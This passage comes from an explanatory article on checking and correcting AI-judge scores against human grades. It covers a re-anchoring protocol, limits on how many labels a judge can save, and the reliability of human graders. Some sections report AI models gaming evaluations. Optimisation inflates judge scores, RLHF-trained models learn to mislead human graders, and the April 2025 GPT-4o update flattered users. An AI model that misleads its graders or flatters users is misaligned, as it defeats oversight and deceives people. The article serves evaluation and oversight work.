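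The curve overrated the unhelpful system by 31 points, so that system failed the check, while the other three new systems passed. An error of 31 points is easy to detect. In the invented example above, an audit of 200 answers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 9 points. With 50 answers, the error would have to be about 18 points for the same chance. In a separate test on programming tasks, the check also detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points.

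Correcting a judge's average score does not make it better at choosing between answers. GPT-5 chose poorly in Landesberg's later best-of-four test, and correcting its scores with a rising curve based on the score alone could not have helped, because such a curve never reverses the order of two answers. That test excluded repeated optimisation, and Landesberg and Narayan studied fixed systems, so neither study shows how well a correction keeps working while a model is repeatedly optimised against the judge.

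### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what a judge can add to a set of human grades. They considered pass-or-fail grading, random samples and methods that are unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, then

effective number of labels / actual number of labels ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

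They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge agrees with the human grades no more often than the candidate passes. The ratio is then at most 2, so 200 human grades combined with unlimited judge grades are worth no more than 400 human grades alone. This condition is likely to hold when an older model judges a new one that may be better.

In the invented example, 200 labels are worth 320 before optimisation and only 229 afterwards. The limit of 2 doesn't strictly apply, because the judge's agreement with people is above the candidate's true pass rate in both cases, but both ratios are still below 2. Dorner and colleagues found similar ratios in their main experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the set of 80 open-ended questions described in the first section. The ratio exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

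High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. If the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it counts A's 5 extra correct answers as wrong and A's 15 mistakes as right, because it made the same mistakes. It scores A at 95 and B at 90, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 90.

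The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the ratio can reach 4. Sampling different kinds of question separately might also help, but in the researchers' tests it rarely gave more than a twofold saving for leading models.

Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving, but they measure it differently. Their costs were 14 times lower than if GPT-5 had graded every answer from all five systems, at about 16 times the judge's price. They used GPT-5 to grade only 5% of the base system's answers and reused the resulting curve for the other four systems. Auditing those four with 200 labels each would reduce the saving to between nine and ten times. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies when the developer assumes nothing about the judge's errors on a new candidate, which is safer after optimisation.

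### A re-anchoring protocol

The following procedure draws on these results and on the earlier sections, although none of the studies above tested it as a whole.

1. Run the old and new versions on the same fresh prompts, which the optimiser has not seen.
2. Have people grade the answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one or what the judge thought of it. Give some answers to two people, and show some to the same person twice.
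3. Choose most of the answers at random, then add extra answers that the judge scored highly, where undeserved credit is most likely.
4. Compute the prediction-powered estimate for each version, and a confidence interval for the difference between them.
5. If the mean difference between human and judge grades has changed since the last round, discard the old correction and recheck the changes that the gate has accepted since then.
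6. Keep these grades separate from any used to improve the judge. Agreement on cases used for tuning can be misleadingly high, as it probably was for Wahi's code judge.

If people grade a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of the rest, the average correction will be distorted unless each group is weighted by its share of all answers. Suppose 500 of 5,000 answers get top scores, and people grade 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If the judge scores the top answers 30 points too high on average and the others 10 points too high, a plain average of the 200 differences between judge and human scores gives a correction of 20 points. Top answers are only a tenth of the total, so the correct figure is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10, or 12 points.

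The number of human labels needed depends on how small a gain the developer needs to confirm. With 200 random labels per version, the estimated gain in the invented example is close to zero, but its margin of error is about ±8 points, so the labels can't quite rule out the 8-point gain in the judge's scores. Halving the margin takes 800 labels per version, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 3 points takes about 3,000 per version. Grading both versions on the same prompts may reduce these numbers. A small team can realistically use human grading to expose large false gains, but not to confirm every small improvement.

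The developer should start a new round of human grading straight away after events such as a new judge, a revised rubric, a different base model, a sudden rise in the score or steadily longer answers. A new judge takes the least work because, as Fiedler notes, the developer can run it on answers that people have already graded if the candidate has not changed. Regular rounds are also needed, because inflation can occur without any of these signs, as when Zhou's accepted wrong answers became shorter. None of these sources establishes how often to hold regular rounds. The number of accepted changes is probably a better guide than the calendar, since each accepted change can alter the judge's error rates.

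Editing a rubric can make a judge less accurate in ways the usual check misses. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) studied edits that seemed natural and kept the original criteria. The judges did as well as before on the benchmarks used to validate the edits, but their accuracy on the intended kind of task fell by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the judges' preferences then picked up the same bias. After a rubric edit, the developer should therefore compare the judge's grades with human grades on the candidate's actual tasks as well as on a standard validation set.

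### How reliable are the people?

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five specialists grade 30 answers from an assistant used at AstraZeneca. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Agreement was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its role. On the last criterion, one specialist marked one answer as falling short and another marked 13.

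The specialists also graded five answers twice and gave the same grade 82% of the time. The judges were often more consistent (Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.92 across three runs), but a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Showing the best judge some human-graded examples raised its agreement with the specialists' majority vote from 0.80 to 0.86. Agreement with the majority means less for criteria on which the specialists hardly agreed, because five other specialists might have reached a different majority. A developer should therefore calculate a separate correction for each criterion, and rewrite any criterion that people can't apply consistently before using it to correct a judge.

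The panel can also change between rounds. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, warns that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that the organisers lose access to the original experts over time. Even the same people may change their standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs but develop those criteria by grading. Someone who has just read 50 evasive answers may start to penalise evasion. If the developer mixes some old answers, unmarked, into each new round, they can distinguish a change in the graders from a change in the candidate.

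Optimisation can make human graders err more often too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people about 3 to 10 minutes to check answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The graders' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. If these figures are percentage points and 27% of a candidate's answers are wrong, as in the invented example, a rise of 24 points would add about 6.5 points to the human pass rate without any real improvement, and re-anchoring would include those points as a real gain.

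More time, access to the source material and specialist graders should all help human grading catch wrong answers. Developers can also add answers they know are wrong and count how many the graders accept. These answers should come from the optimised candidate, because obvious mistakes would make the graders look more reliable than they are. Where a ground-truth check exists, using it is better than asking people.

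Different kinds of human evidence can disagree. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, did well with trial users but worried some expert testers. According to OpenAI, user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably strengthened the model's tendency to flatter. More of the same feedback would therefore not have revealed the problem. The testers had not explicitly reported flattery either, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

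The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over its testers. OpenAI also concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. A vague complaint from a few experts can't go into a correction formula, but it can justify delaying a launch to collect blind grades on the behaviour that worries them. For GPT-4o, graders could have checked whether the model agreed with users who were wrong, a separate question from whether users liked its answers.
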